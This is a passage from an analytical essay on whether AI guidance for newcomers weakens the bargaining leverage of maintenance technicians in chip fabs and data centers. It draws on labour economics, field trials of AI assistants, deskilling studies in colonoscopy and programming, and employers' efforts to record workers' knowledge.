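None of this yet gives the expert leverage. In Kremer's model, employers compete for workers, wages depend on skill, and nobody bargains or strikes. An expert in the one task left to humans therefore earns no more than an equally skilled worker elsewhere. Autor leaves open in his slides whether a bottleneck amounts to growing scarcity, and for a maintainer that depends on who else can do the job.

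The 0.5 in the ten-task example can represent the quality of the replacement's work. The owner's loss when the expert leaves is then the combined quality of the other nine tasks multiplied by the difference in quality between the expert's work and the replacement's.

| Quality of the other nine tasks | Expert | Replacement | Loss when the expert leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 each | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
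| 0.999 each | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 each | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.999 each | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Automation alone increases the owner's loss if the expert leaves. But if AI guidance raises the replacement's quality above about 0.66, the expert is in a weaker position than before any automation. The focus mechanism could even help the owner, because a newcomer who has all day for one fault while machines do everything else may come much closer to the expert's quality than one who has to rush.

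A shorter replacement time can also cancel the workers' gain. If automation raised the hypothetical fab's output as much as in the ten-task example, a shutdown would cost about $15.7 million a day instead of $10 million. But if replacement time fell from 60 days to 38, the total loss before the workers were replaced would stay about the same, at $600 million.

An owner may gain bargaining power without using the replacements. Joshua Gans observes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes believable, its effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker's contribution may grow while the firm's alternatives also improve. The Federal Reserve economists Leduc and Liu argue in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* that the threat of automation weakens workers in wage negotiations even if the employer never carries it out. By the same logic, a guidance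 system that has performed well in a few drills could weaken the bargaining position of maintainers who still do every repair themselves, provided it is good enough for both sides to believe in it.

Scarce workers are sometimes also a bottleneck. Fortune (2026) reports that electricians, plumbers and heating and cooling technicians earn large premiums, especially for building data centers. It compares this to a scenario by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI improves in sudden jumps and workers whose tasks it can't yet do get large but temporary raises. The construction boom would probably have raised these wages anyway, so they are weak evidence that automation strengthens the remaining workers. High wages also attract trainees who can eventually replace the current workers.

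### Whether automation removes the easy part or the expert part

The best evidence on how automation changes scarcity comes from a study of 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that expertise earns a wage premium because people without it can't do the job. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter. Automating the easy tasks therefore leaves a more demanding job that pays more and that fewer people can do, while automating the hard tasks lets more people in and lowers pay.

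Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
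| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. To see whether the pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using software to match tasks by meaning. They scored a task as more expert when its description used uncommon, field-specific words. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to rise in pay and shrink in employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to fall in pay and grow in employment. As a further check, they used each occupation's routine tasks in 1977 to predict changes in its expertise, pay and employment, and the predictions held up.

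This is good evidence about wages, but applying it to maintainers requires some care. A score based on vocabulary may miss tacit knowledge, since a phrase like "listen to the pump" contains no technical words. Higher pay also doesn't necessarily give workers the power to stop a plant. When an occupation becomes more expert, fewer people are qualified to do it. A smaller group may find it easier to unite, but is also cheaper for an owner to buy off.

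Whether maintainers resemble the accounting clerks or the inventory clerks depends on which technology reaches them. A machine that cleans its own chamber removes an easy task and leaves technicians with the hard faults. AI guidance is meant to take over the expert part of the job and leave the handwork. Thompson's example of this second kind of change, reported by MIT Sloan, is taxi driving. Drivers once needed detailed knowledge of local streets, but satellite navigation supplied it to anyone who could drive. The result was lower wages and many more drivers, without the need for driverless cars. This is a very strong precedent for the view that maintainers will lose leverage early, though finding a route is a far more regular problem than finding an unfamiliar fault in a lithography machine.

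Owners can also change which tasks make up a job. Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI can lead firms to redraw jobs without automating anything, by reducing how much context is lost when one person hands work to another. A chipmaker could keep a few expert diagnosticians in a remote centre and have them direct newcomers at many plants through headsets. The diagnosticians would be extremely hard to replace, and they could stop every plant at once by refusing to work. The technicians on site, who might have been just as hard to replace before, would have little leverage.

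Both sides can therefore accept that a stoppage will cost more in a highly automated plant. They disagree about how easily maintenance workers can be replaced, and above all about who can do the rarest repairs.

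## Whether AI guidance lets a newcomer do an experienced technician's work

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which newcomers with AI guidance took over maintenance in a working fab or data center. The closest evidence comes from customer support, assembly benches, a factory inspection job and a few experiments in which novices got machines working. On the whole, this evidence supports the erosion argument for problems the software has many past examples of. There is hardly any evidence either way about faults that occur once every few years.

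### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it diagnosing the problem, while the customer carried out the steps on the computer. Because the work is mostly diagnosis, it is closer to a maintainer's job than it may sound.

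The company introduced an AI assistant, a version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company had few trainers and a limited budget, so people in the same team got access at different times. This made it possible to compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who didn't.

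With the assistant, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth solved about as many per hour as before, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Newcomers who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that newcomers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

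The software's training probably explains why novices gained most. The supplier trained it on past chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long that took, and gave extra weight to top performers' chats. The model could then learn habits that those agents might never have described, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. The best agents had little to learn from suggestions based on their own habits. For this kind of work, then, the software captured some of what experts knew but had not written down.

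If AI guidance shortened maintainers' training in the same proportion, replacing them in the invented chip fab would take 12 to 15 days instead of 60, and the owner's expected loss from a walkout would fall from $180 million to between $36 million and $45 million. Maintainers would lose much of their leverage, though this assumes that a newcomer who matches the ordinary experienced worker is good enough to run the plant.

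The assistant shortened chats by about 10 per cent on the two most common topics, payroll and account access, by 14 per cent on moderately rare topics and by 11 per cent on the rarest. These results may not mean that experts will lose their advantage on rare faults, because even the rarest topics made up a tenth of all conversations. That would be about 300,000 chats in a dataset of 3 million, whereas a technician may meet a particular lithography fault twice in a career. The assistant offered no suggestions on topics where it had too little data.

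AI guidance can also speed up work without reducing repeat problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customer ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back for help within three days. The equivalent in a fab would be a machine that restarts quickly but stops again two days later.

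A newcomer may depend on the assistant for a long time. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) randomly assigned 1,174 adults to solve a business problem online with or without AI. AI helped everyone and helped less educated people most, but education still affected how well participants did when they then worked without it. The support agents did learn something, since those who had used the assistant for several months worked faster than they used to even during outages. During a walkout, a newcomer's dependence on the assistant hardly matters to the owner as long as the system stays on.

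### Guided assembly and inspection

Augmented-reality headsets and glasses can help with the manual side of maintenance by laying instructions over the wearer's view of the job. According to *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026), a review of the field, several controlled studies found that this guidance made assembly and maintenance faster and reduced errors, compared with instructions on paper or a screen. For training, the average benefit is about 0.6 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical trainee above roughly 73 per cent of those who trained in other ways. But most of the studies were small and took place in laboratories, and few checked whether people remembered the skill later or could do a task they hadn't trained for.

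Individual trials are less consistent than the averages suggest. *Potential of digital technologies in counteracting long-standing deficits in hemodialysis machine training* summarises three of them. In one, 36 people learned a 19-step maintenance job on a dosing pump, and those who trained in virtual reality took longer and made more errors than those who trained in pairs or by video. In another, 30 people learned an assembly job, and those with headsets made fewer errors but took longer than those with paper instructions. In a third, with 20 people, results were better with headsets than with paper.

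More recent work adds cameras that check each stage. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) tested one such system on eight people and found no effect on completion time or the number of failed stages. Eight people are too few to rule out a useful benefit.

In most of these trials, someone already knew the correct procedure and the equipment only had to display it. An AI system that guides a newcomer through a job with no written procedure also has to work out the steps. *Guided Reality* (2025) tested software that generates visual instructions from a user's request, on 100 steps from 15 tasks. The software got the plan wrong in 17 steps and failed to create or place the visual guidance correctly in 18 more. The grading was strict, and some of the guidance marked wrong would still have helped. Even so, a technician with a vacuum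 chamber open could not safely follow instructions that were wrong in about a third of the steps.

The system should also detect the newcomer's mistakes, because the newcomer often won't notice them. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of AI that interprets video from a wearer's point of view, concludes that current models are still unreliable at detecting mistakes as they happen. In one example from *Omni-Life* (2026), a set of tests for real-time assistants, a person building a toy excavator asked the assistant to watch and correct any errors. The assistant commented on the initial alignment within the first second but gave no warning when the person fitted the arm backwards. A fab could use sensors to catch some mistakes that the assistant misses, since a leak test detects a badly fitted seal without needing video of the installation.

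AI has come closest to making experience unnecessary in inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory in which experienced workers looked for defects in pictures of products. All of them saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heat map of possible defects. Workers with the heat map caught 93.0 per cent of defective products, against 82.0 per cent for workers with only the score. The AI alone caught 92.9 per cent. The workers' own judgement therefore added almost nothing to the detection rate when they had the heat map and lowered it when they didn't, presumably because they overruled correct scores. The experiment included no novices, but a novice who simply accepted the AI's verdict would probably have done no worse.

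### Finding and fixing faults

A few experiments have asked novices to repair something with AI help. In the simplest, Frederiksen's *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), 20 people at a university reconnected a box of wires by talking to an animated robot face. They told it whether a sticker was blue or green, and it told them which four of ten numbered wires to connect. Nineteen got the lamp to light. No group tried the task without the robot, and a printed card with two wiring lists would probably have worked too. The experiment does show that a spoken guide can keep track of the repair through questions, small talk and changes of language.

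In a harder test, Ham, Kim and colleagues (2026, *SPINE*) planted faults in two models of two-armed robot and had a robotics novice get each robot working again with SPINE, a guidance system that runs inside the AI coding tool Claude Code. SPINE gathers evidence, edits faulty software, gives the novice one manual step at a time and retests the robot after each repair. For comparison, seven people worked on the first robot and nine on the second without SPINE. They used Claude Code, the same reference materials and whatever expertise they had.

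On the first robot, the novice with SPINE fixed every fault, taking an average of 10 minutes 20 seconds. The comparison group fixed 76 per cent and took almost 15 minutes. The table groups the seven test cases by type of fault to show where the difference arose. Ham and colleagues also ran each case once without SPINE's instructions for physical repairs, and the last column gives those results.

| Type of fault | Comparison group | Novice with SPINE | SPINE without physical repair instructions |
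|---|---|---|---|
| Software only (2 cases) | 46% fixed | 100% fixed | 100% fixed |
| Hardware only (3 cases) | 100% fixed | 100% fixed | 33% fixed |
| Both (2 cases) | 68% fixed | 100% fixed | 50% fixed |

On the second robot, the comparison group fixed 99 per cent of the faults, so SPINE could only make the work faster, and it cut the average time by 38 per cent.

This is the best available evidence that a guided newcomer can diagnose a machine, but it doesn't compare a novice with a veteran technician. The comparison group also had an AI assistant and was not a panel of specialists in these robots. The hardware faults were loose cables, broken cables, a broken camera and a pressed emergency-stop button, none of which takes years of practice to fix. SPINE ran only three times on each case, and Ham and colleagues chose the faults.

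The last column matters most for leverage. Without the physical repair instructions, the system worked for 45 minutes on the robot with the pressed emergency-stop button and failed to restart it. Those instructions came from documentation and from an operator who confirmed them while the robot still worked. An owner who collects such instructions while maintainers cooperate can use them later without the maintainers' consent. An owner who waits until a walkout may find that nothing was written down, as in the French tobacco workshops. One run per case is weak evidence for this, but the drop is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

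Some evidence suggests that ordinary experience helps less with diagnosis than people assume. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a set of questions about faults in industrial equipment. People who said they had worked with air-handling units, which condition the air in large buildings, answered 43.8 per cent of the questions on those units correctly. People with experience of chillers, which also cool many data centers, answered 41.7 per cent of the chiller questions correctly. The best respondent scored 67.5 per cent on the 40 questions. Leading language models correctly answered many of the questions that the practitioners got wrong, although the models seemed better at recognising familiar fault vocabulary than at reasoning from the evidence to a cause. Practitioners might well do better beside a real chiller that they can listen to and touch. Still, if half of experienced technicians would misdiagnose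 a fault, a newcomer with software has a lower standard to meet.

The AI's share of such work can also grow quickly. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a robot dog fetch a ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, against six for the other, and took about half as long on the tasks both finished. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team believed false information online, gave up on the easiest way to connect and needed a hint from the organisers.

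Claude could not do the tasks alone at that time, according to Ilie, Freeman and Troy, who wrote up a second round of the experiment. Less than a year later, Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* reports, a newer model finished a subset of them about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. A researcher connected the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands, which is roughly what Davidson and Hadshar call AI-directed human labour. But most of the difficulty was in the software, and the robot wasn't broken. With only eight volunteers and one robot dog, the experiment is weak evidence of how a newcomer would cope with a worn valve.

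### Eight weeks at a laboratory bench

The largest test of AI help with difficult manual work was much less encouraging. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for eight weeks of hands-on work, in 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Nobody supervised the work or taught the methods. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of procedures, against 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion, although they see signs of a modest benefit.

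The result is encouraging for maintenance workers. The models did very well on written biology tests, but the people who used them mostly failed in the lab, much as Collins's laser builders failed with written sources. However, only nine people in all finished, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Participants also had to find the right procedure themselves and describe their problems to a chatbot, whereas a fab owner would supply tested procedures, a system connected to the machine's sensors and perhaps an expert on a video link. And the trial used models from the summer of 2025, before the improvement that Anthropic measured with its robot dog. It is therefore good evidence that a general chatbot was not enough in 2025, but weaker evidence about purpose-built guidance now.

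### Engineers against algorithms in chipmaking

A well-known contest in chipmaking tested process design, which is engineers' work, rather than machine repair. Etching uses a plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut shapes into a wafer. An engineer has to find settings for pressure, power, gas flow and temperature that produce the right shape, and each trial costs money. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the equipment maker Lam Research, describes a game based on this search. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a simulated wafer. Each set of conditions they tried cost an imaginary $1,000, plus $1,000 for every batch, and the player who reached the target at the lowest cost won.

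Three senior engineers with more than seven years' experience played against three juniors with less than one. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress. The best senior reached the target for $105,000.

Three algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, then played 100 times each. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the process from the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. One run that the team allowed to continue reached the target after spending $739,000.

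The best results came when the expert engineer started and an algorithm finished. The engineer made quick progress at first but struggled near the end to satisfy all the requirements at once, which the algorithms did well. With the best algorithm and handover point, the typical cost fell to $52,000. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little information, while handing over too late wasted money on the engineer's last attempts.

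The cost fell by half, but an expert was still needed. However, Kanarik and colleagues suggested that algorithms might have the advantage for most of the job when a process only needs retuning, for example when engineers transfer it to another machine. Retuning is much closer to the recalibration a maintainer does after cleaning a chamber. The contest therefore suggests that experience matters most when the problem is unfamiliar and least in routine recalibration.

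The result is old by AI standards. The algorithms had no built-in knowledge of plasma physics and didn't use the images that the engineers could see. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with some built-in knowledge could take over earlier. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about etching, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with them, or a version on real wafers.

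Later work has addressed other questions. A talk at a 2024 meeting of the Materials Research Society (MRS, 2024) described using the same simulated process to compare the value of experience and education, and to measure how well training works. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting the shape of an etched hole, lists AI work on choosing settings, detecting machine drift and forecasting results. This work could help an owner, but it doesn't let a newcomer do an expert's job.

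Language models have reached the laboratories where engineers work out why a chip failed. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that plans an analysis and calls on other tools, but it calls language models made specially for chipmaking "still premature". *SemiFA* (2026) adds live data from the production equipment, including alarms and sensor readings. It states that nobody had previously applied such AI agents to chip failure analysis, which overlooks the 2025 assistant, and suggests that the secrecy of chip factories' data is one reason for the lack of earlier work. That secrecy also limits what outsiders can know about the whole subject, because a chipmaker that had trained newcomers to replace its technicians in a week would have good reason not to disclose it.

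### How long a technician takes to qualify

Training programmes give a rough idea of how long it takes to prepare replacements, but they mostly cover classroom learning. Intel says it will require a one-year associate degree in chipmaking, still in development, for its future Ohio fab. Such a course teaches safety, equipment and the basics of how chips work. Graduates then have to learn particular machines, so the year covers only the early part of their preparation.

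The US Department of Labor's *Semiconductor Processing Technician* (2025), an official outline for apprenticeships, measures progress by ability as well as by time. Supervisors rate each task from 0 to 4. A 2 means the apprentice finished the task with significant assistance, and a 4 means the apprentice did all of it successfully and independently. Employers who use the ability-based version don't have to count hours, so if AI guidance speeds up learning, their apprentices should reach 4 sooner. But a newcomer who can do the job only with AI guidance from a headset is hard to place on that scale. A training officer might rate the work a 2, but during a strike the owner would care only that the machine was running.

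Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long technicians in fabs or data centers take to become fully competent, or shown that AI guidance has shortened that time. Companies have given plenty of promising accounts. *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026), an article on Microsoft's own news site, describes technicians in Singapore who use an assistant trained on manuals, machine data and their colleagues' expert knowledge. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* reports on software that shows a new engineer what a long-departed predecessor was trying to do.

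McKinsey's *Rewiring maintenance with gen AI* reports that an AI assistant cut unscheduled downtime by as much as 90 per cent and maintenance labour costs by a third. The 90 per cent figure is a best case, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the assistant's effect from that of other changes. The assistant guided machine operators through repairs, which the tobacco mechanics had refused to allow. If that works even moderately well, an owner may not need to hire from outside the plant to replace mechanics.

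Technicians are currently scarce outside the plant. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, cites an estimated shortage of 59,000 to 146,000 technicians and engineers by 2029. Arizona State University's *Foundations for Equipment Technician Program* offers free training to help fill more than 300 technician jobs by the end of 2027. The shortage helps maintainers for now, because an owner can't easily hire someone else's technicians during a walkout. It also gives every chipmaker a strong reason to pay for guidance that lets less qualified people do the work, even if its managers haven't considered strikes.

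### Which maintenance work the evidence covers

The evidence that guidance can let a newcomer do preventive maintenance is fairly good. The work follows known steps, as the tasks in the guided assembly trials did, so a careful newcomer with a well-tested procedure could probably do much of it after short training. The main doubt is about the cost of mistakes. The trials used pumps, wires and toys, while a mistake in a fab can ruin a batch of nearly finished wafers.

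In fault diagnosis, guided novices can do very well when a fault has occurred often or someone has written down how to check for it, as they did with SPINE. No trial has compared guided newcomers with veterans on faults that were new to both the newcomers and the software. Such a comparison would test the claim that defenders of expertise make.

There is no direct evidence on whether AI guidance lets newcomers do rare major repairs, such as replacing the light source of a lithography machine. These repairs involve long sequences of steps and delicate handling, and there are few past examples to draw on. The most similar trial is the laboratory bench trial, in which over 90 per cent of both groups failed. A plant's own technicians may not be the right comparison, because many of them have never done such a repair and would call the manufacturer.

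## Whether working under AI guidance drains or captures expertise

Trials that last a few hours or weeks measure what a newcomer can do with AI help. Over several years, AI guidance may also change what the workforce knows without it. People call this deskilling, a word that covers three processes. Practised workers may lose skills they no longer use, newcomers may never acquire them, and the employer may record what workers know, which is central to Braverman's account. All three can weaken maintainers, but only recording their knowledge also makes the owner safer.

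### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

The closest evidence on practised workers losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera on a flexible tube. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed such software in late 2021. Because the clinics were in a trial, they used the software on some days and not others, which allowed a comparison of the doctors' unaided work before and after they got used to AI.

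The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

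But AI may not have caused all of the fall, or even most of it. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each search took. The mix of patients also changed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as would happen if those clinics had begun with a few lucky months. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before the clinics introduced it. The study had no clinics without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

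*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

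| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Some of them did few colonoscopies in the final period, so the trial could have missed a modest change in their unaided skill.

Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so their different results don't reflect a dispute between rival research groups. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The decline among the Polish doctors may therefore reflect a temporary lapse of attention. If so, a veteran technician who took off the headset would probably recover fairly soon.

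These findings may not apply to rare repairs. The doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies, whereas a technician may go years without doing a particular repair. Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade applies more strongly to that technician, but neither study tests it.

### Programmers learning a new tool

The evidence that newcomers may fail to learn is stronger, because it comes from a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

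The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck and solving the problems themselves.

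Some ways of using AI did much less harm than others. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members into six patterns of AI use.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
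| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI for explanations or concepts did about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners.

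In another comparison, nine people pasted the AI's code into their work and nine retyped it by hand, and the two groups' quiz scores did not differ noticeably. Retyping code is a little like following a headset's instructions, since the person carries out every step without having to know why. If the same is true of repairs, a newcomer could replace a hundred seals under guidance and still not know what to do when one leaked for an unfamiliar reason.

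The experiment lasted about an hour, whereas technicians learn over years. The participants received a flat fee and had little reason to remember Trio afterwards. The assistant was also an older model, though Shen and Tamkin expect people to understand even less when tools do more of the work.

Some evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging, such as the customer-support agents' continued speed when their AI assistant was down. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records, so it is weak evidence. The difference from less encouraging findings may be how much the software leaves the learner to do. A trainee shown a box around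 a suspicious spot still has to judge the spot, while someone given finished code has almost nothing left to work out.

Programmers report mixed effects from using AI. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 per cent of those surveyed named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share reported significant learning benefits. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said they discussed problems with colleagues less when using AI, though they found and fixed bugs about as often. If maintenance technicians also talked less with colleagues, newcomers would hear fewer of the repair stories through which Orr's photocopier technicians passed on what they knew.

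### What employers record

An employer can keep a skill its workers are losing if it first records enough of what they do. The clearest industrial example is a trial at Daikin, a Japanese maker of air conditioners, of an AI system that diagnoses faults in factory equipment. Hitachi (2025) announced the trial with the stated aim of turning tacit knowledge about maintenance into knowledge the organisation holds. According to the trade publication Refindustry, the system draws on equipment drawings, maintenance records and Hitachi's own method of analysing failures. In a preliminary test, it identified the cause and recommended a repair within 10 seconds, with over 90 per cent accuracy. Hitachi rates the system's performance as equal to or better than that of Daikin's standard maintenance technicians, but this does not show how it compares with the best ones.

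Past repair records were not enough on their own. In a workshop presentation, Hitachi (2026) explains that an early version, which searched old cases, could handle only familiar problems such as refrigerant leaks. The later version also uses the structure of the equipment to reason about how one fault could cause another. On its research site, Hitachi reports that accuracy rose from 67 per cent with general-purpose AI to over 90 per cent with the new system. This weakens the idea that veterans can protect themselves by not writing down their repairs, because the owner already has the equipment drawings. But a single accuracy figure for all faults gives little indication of how well the system diagnoses the rarest ones.

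Hitachi turned this work into a commercial product in February 2026. There seem to be no public reports of a technician losing a job to it, and according to Refindustry, Hitachi built it partly because of a shortage of skilled technicians.

Meta tried to record office work on a much larger scale. In April 2026, Fortune reported that the company was installing software on its American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's technology chief imagined AI agents that would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them.

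Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some feared that the data would train their replacements. Meta suspended the recording in June, right after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. It is therefore hard to tell how much the petition achieved. Meta has not said whether it used the data to train any model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a model trained on the recordings has replaced anyone.

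Other companies are recording people's hands. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where workers wear head cameras or smart glasses that film their work. One woman, who packs aprons for $90 a month, had worn a camera three times and learned from NPR's reporter that the footage was for training robots. Robots are unlikely to take over many such jobs in India soon, because they cost more to run than people. A local company that sells such data also has its own staff screw bottle lids on and off about 100 times while holding robot claws.

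Much of the data goes to foreign clients, so the people filmed may not be the ones the robots replace. A fab's technicians could refuse to wear cameras and still be replaced by a robot trained on footage of other workers. For now, though, repair records are a greater threat to maintainers than footage of handwork, which helps mainly once a robot can use it.

### An owner's dependence and a worker's leverage

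When AI guidance erodes skill, the remaining workers become more powerful only if some of them still have the skill. Suppose a rare fault stops the invented fab, where each day of downtime costs $10 million. Someone who understands the fault can fix it in two days. Without such a person, the plant is down for 20 days while people experiment or the manufacturer sends help.

| Who can fix the fault quickly | Cost if everyone works | Cost if maintainers refuse | Extra cost of refusal |
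|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the technicians | $20 million | $200 million | $180 million |
| Two veterans | $20 million | $200 million | $180 million |
| Nobody | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| Any newcomer with AI guidance | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |

Maintainers' leverage over the owner is limited to the extra cost of their refusing to work. When nobody can fix a fault, the owner stands to lose a lot, but a walkout doesn't make the repair take any longer. A worker could exploit the owner's vulnerability only by causing the fault, which is sabotage rather than a refusal to work. When AI guidance lets any newcomer fix the fault, maintainers have equally little leverage over it, and the owner saves $180 million each time it occurs.

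Most technicians also lose leverage when only two veterans keep the skill, even though carrying out the threat would cost the employer as much as before. The two veterans can now make the threat without the other technicians, who need their support much as the production workers in the French tobacco factories needed the mechanics.

The example covers only one fault, and technicians who can't fix it may still have leverage through their ordinary work if replacements are slow to arrive. If only the manufacturer's engineers understand the machine, or only one software company can keep the guidance running, the owner depends on those outsiders instead and has to worry that they will refuse to help.

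### How the last experts disappear

A plant that depends on a few veterans can end up with nobody who understands its faults, without anyone choosing that outcome. AI guidance makes long apprenticeships look wasteful, because newcomers can do most of the daily work after a short course. As the veterans retire, the owner cuts the apprenticeships, or keeps them but has the apprentices follow instructions from a headset.

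Suppose six technicians know how to fix a rare fault, one retires every two years, and nobody new learns the repair. After eight years only two are left, and their leverage is at its highest. Four years later both have retired and that leverage is gone. If the fault occurs once every five years on average, there is about a 45 per cent chance that it doesn't occur in those last four years. In that case, an apprentice hired during that time would never see a veteran fix it, and a camera would have no repair to record.

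An employer could avoid this by paying to maintain the skill. Airlines have pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators for the same reason. A fab could plant faults in a machine that is out of production and have technicians find them with the headset off. It could also rotate people through the difficult repairs, or make newcomers propose a diagnosis before they see the software's. In the example, an extra $180 million every five years comes to $36 million a year, so the owner could spend a lot on drills and still save money.

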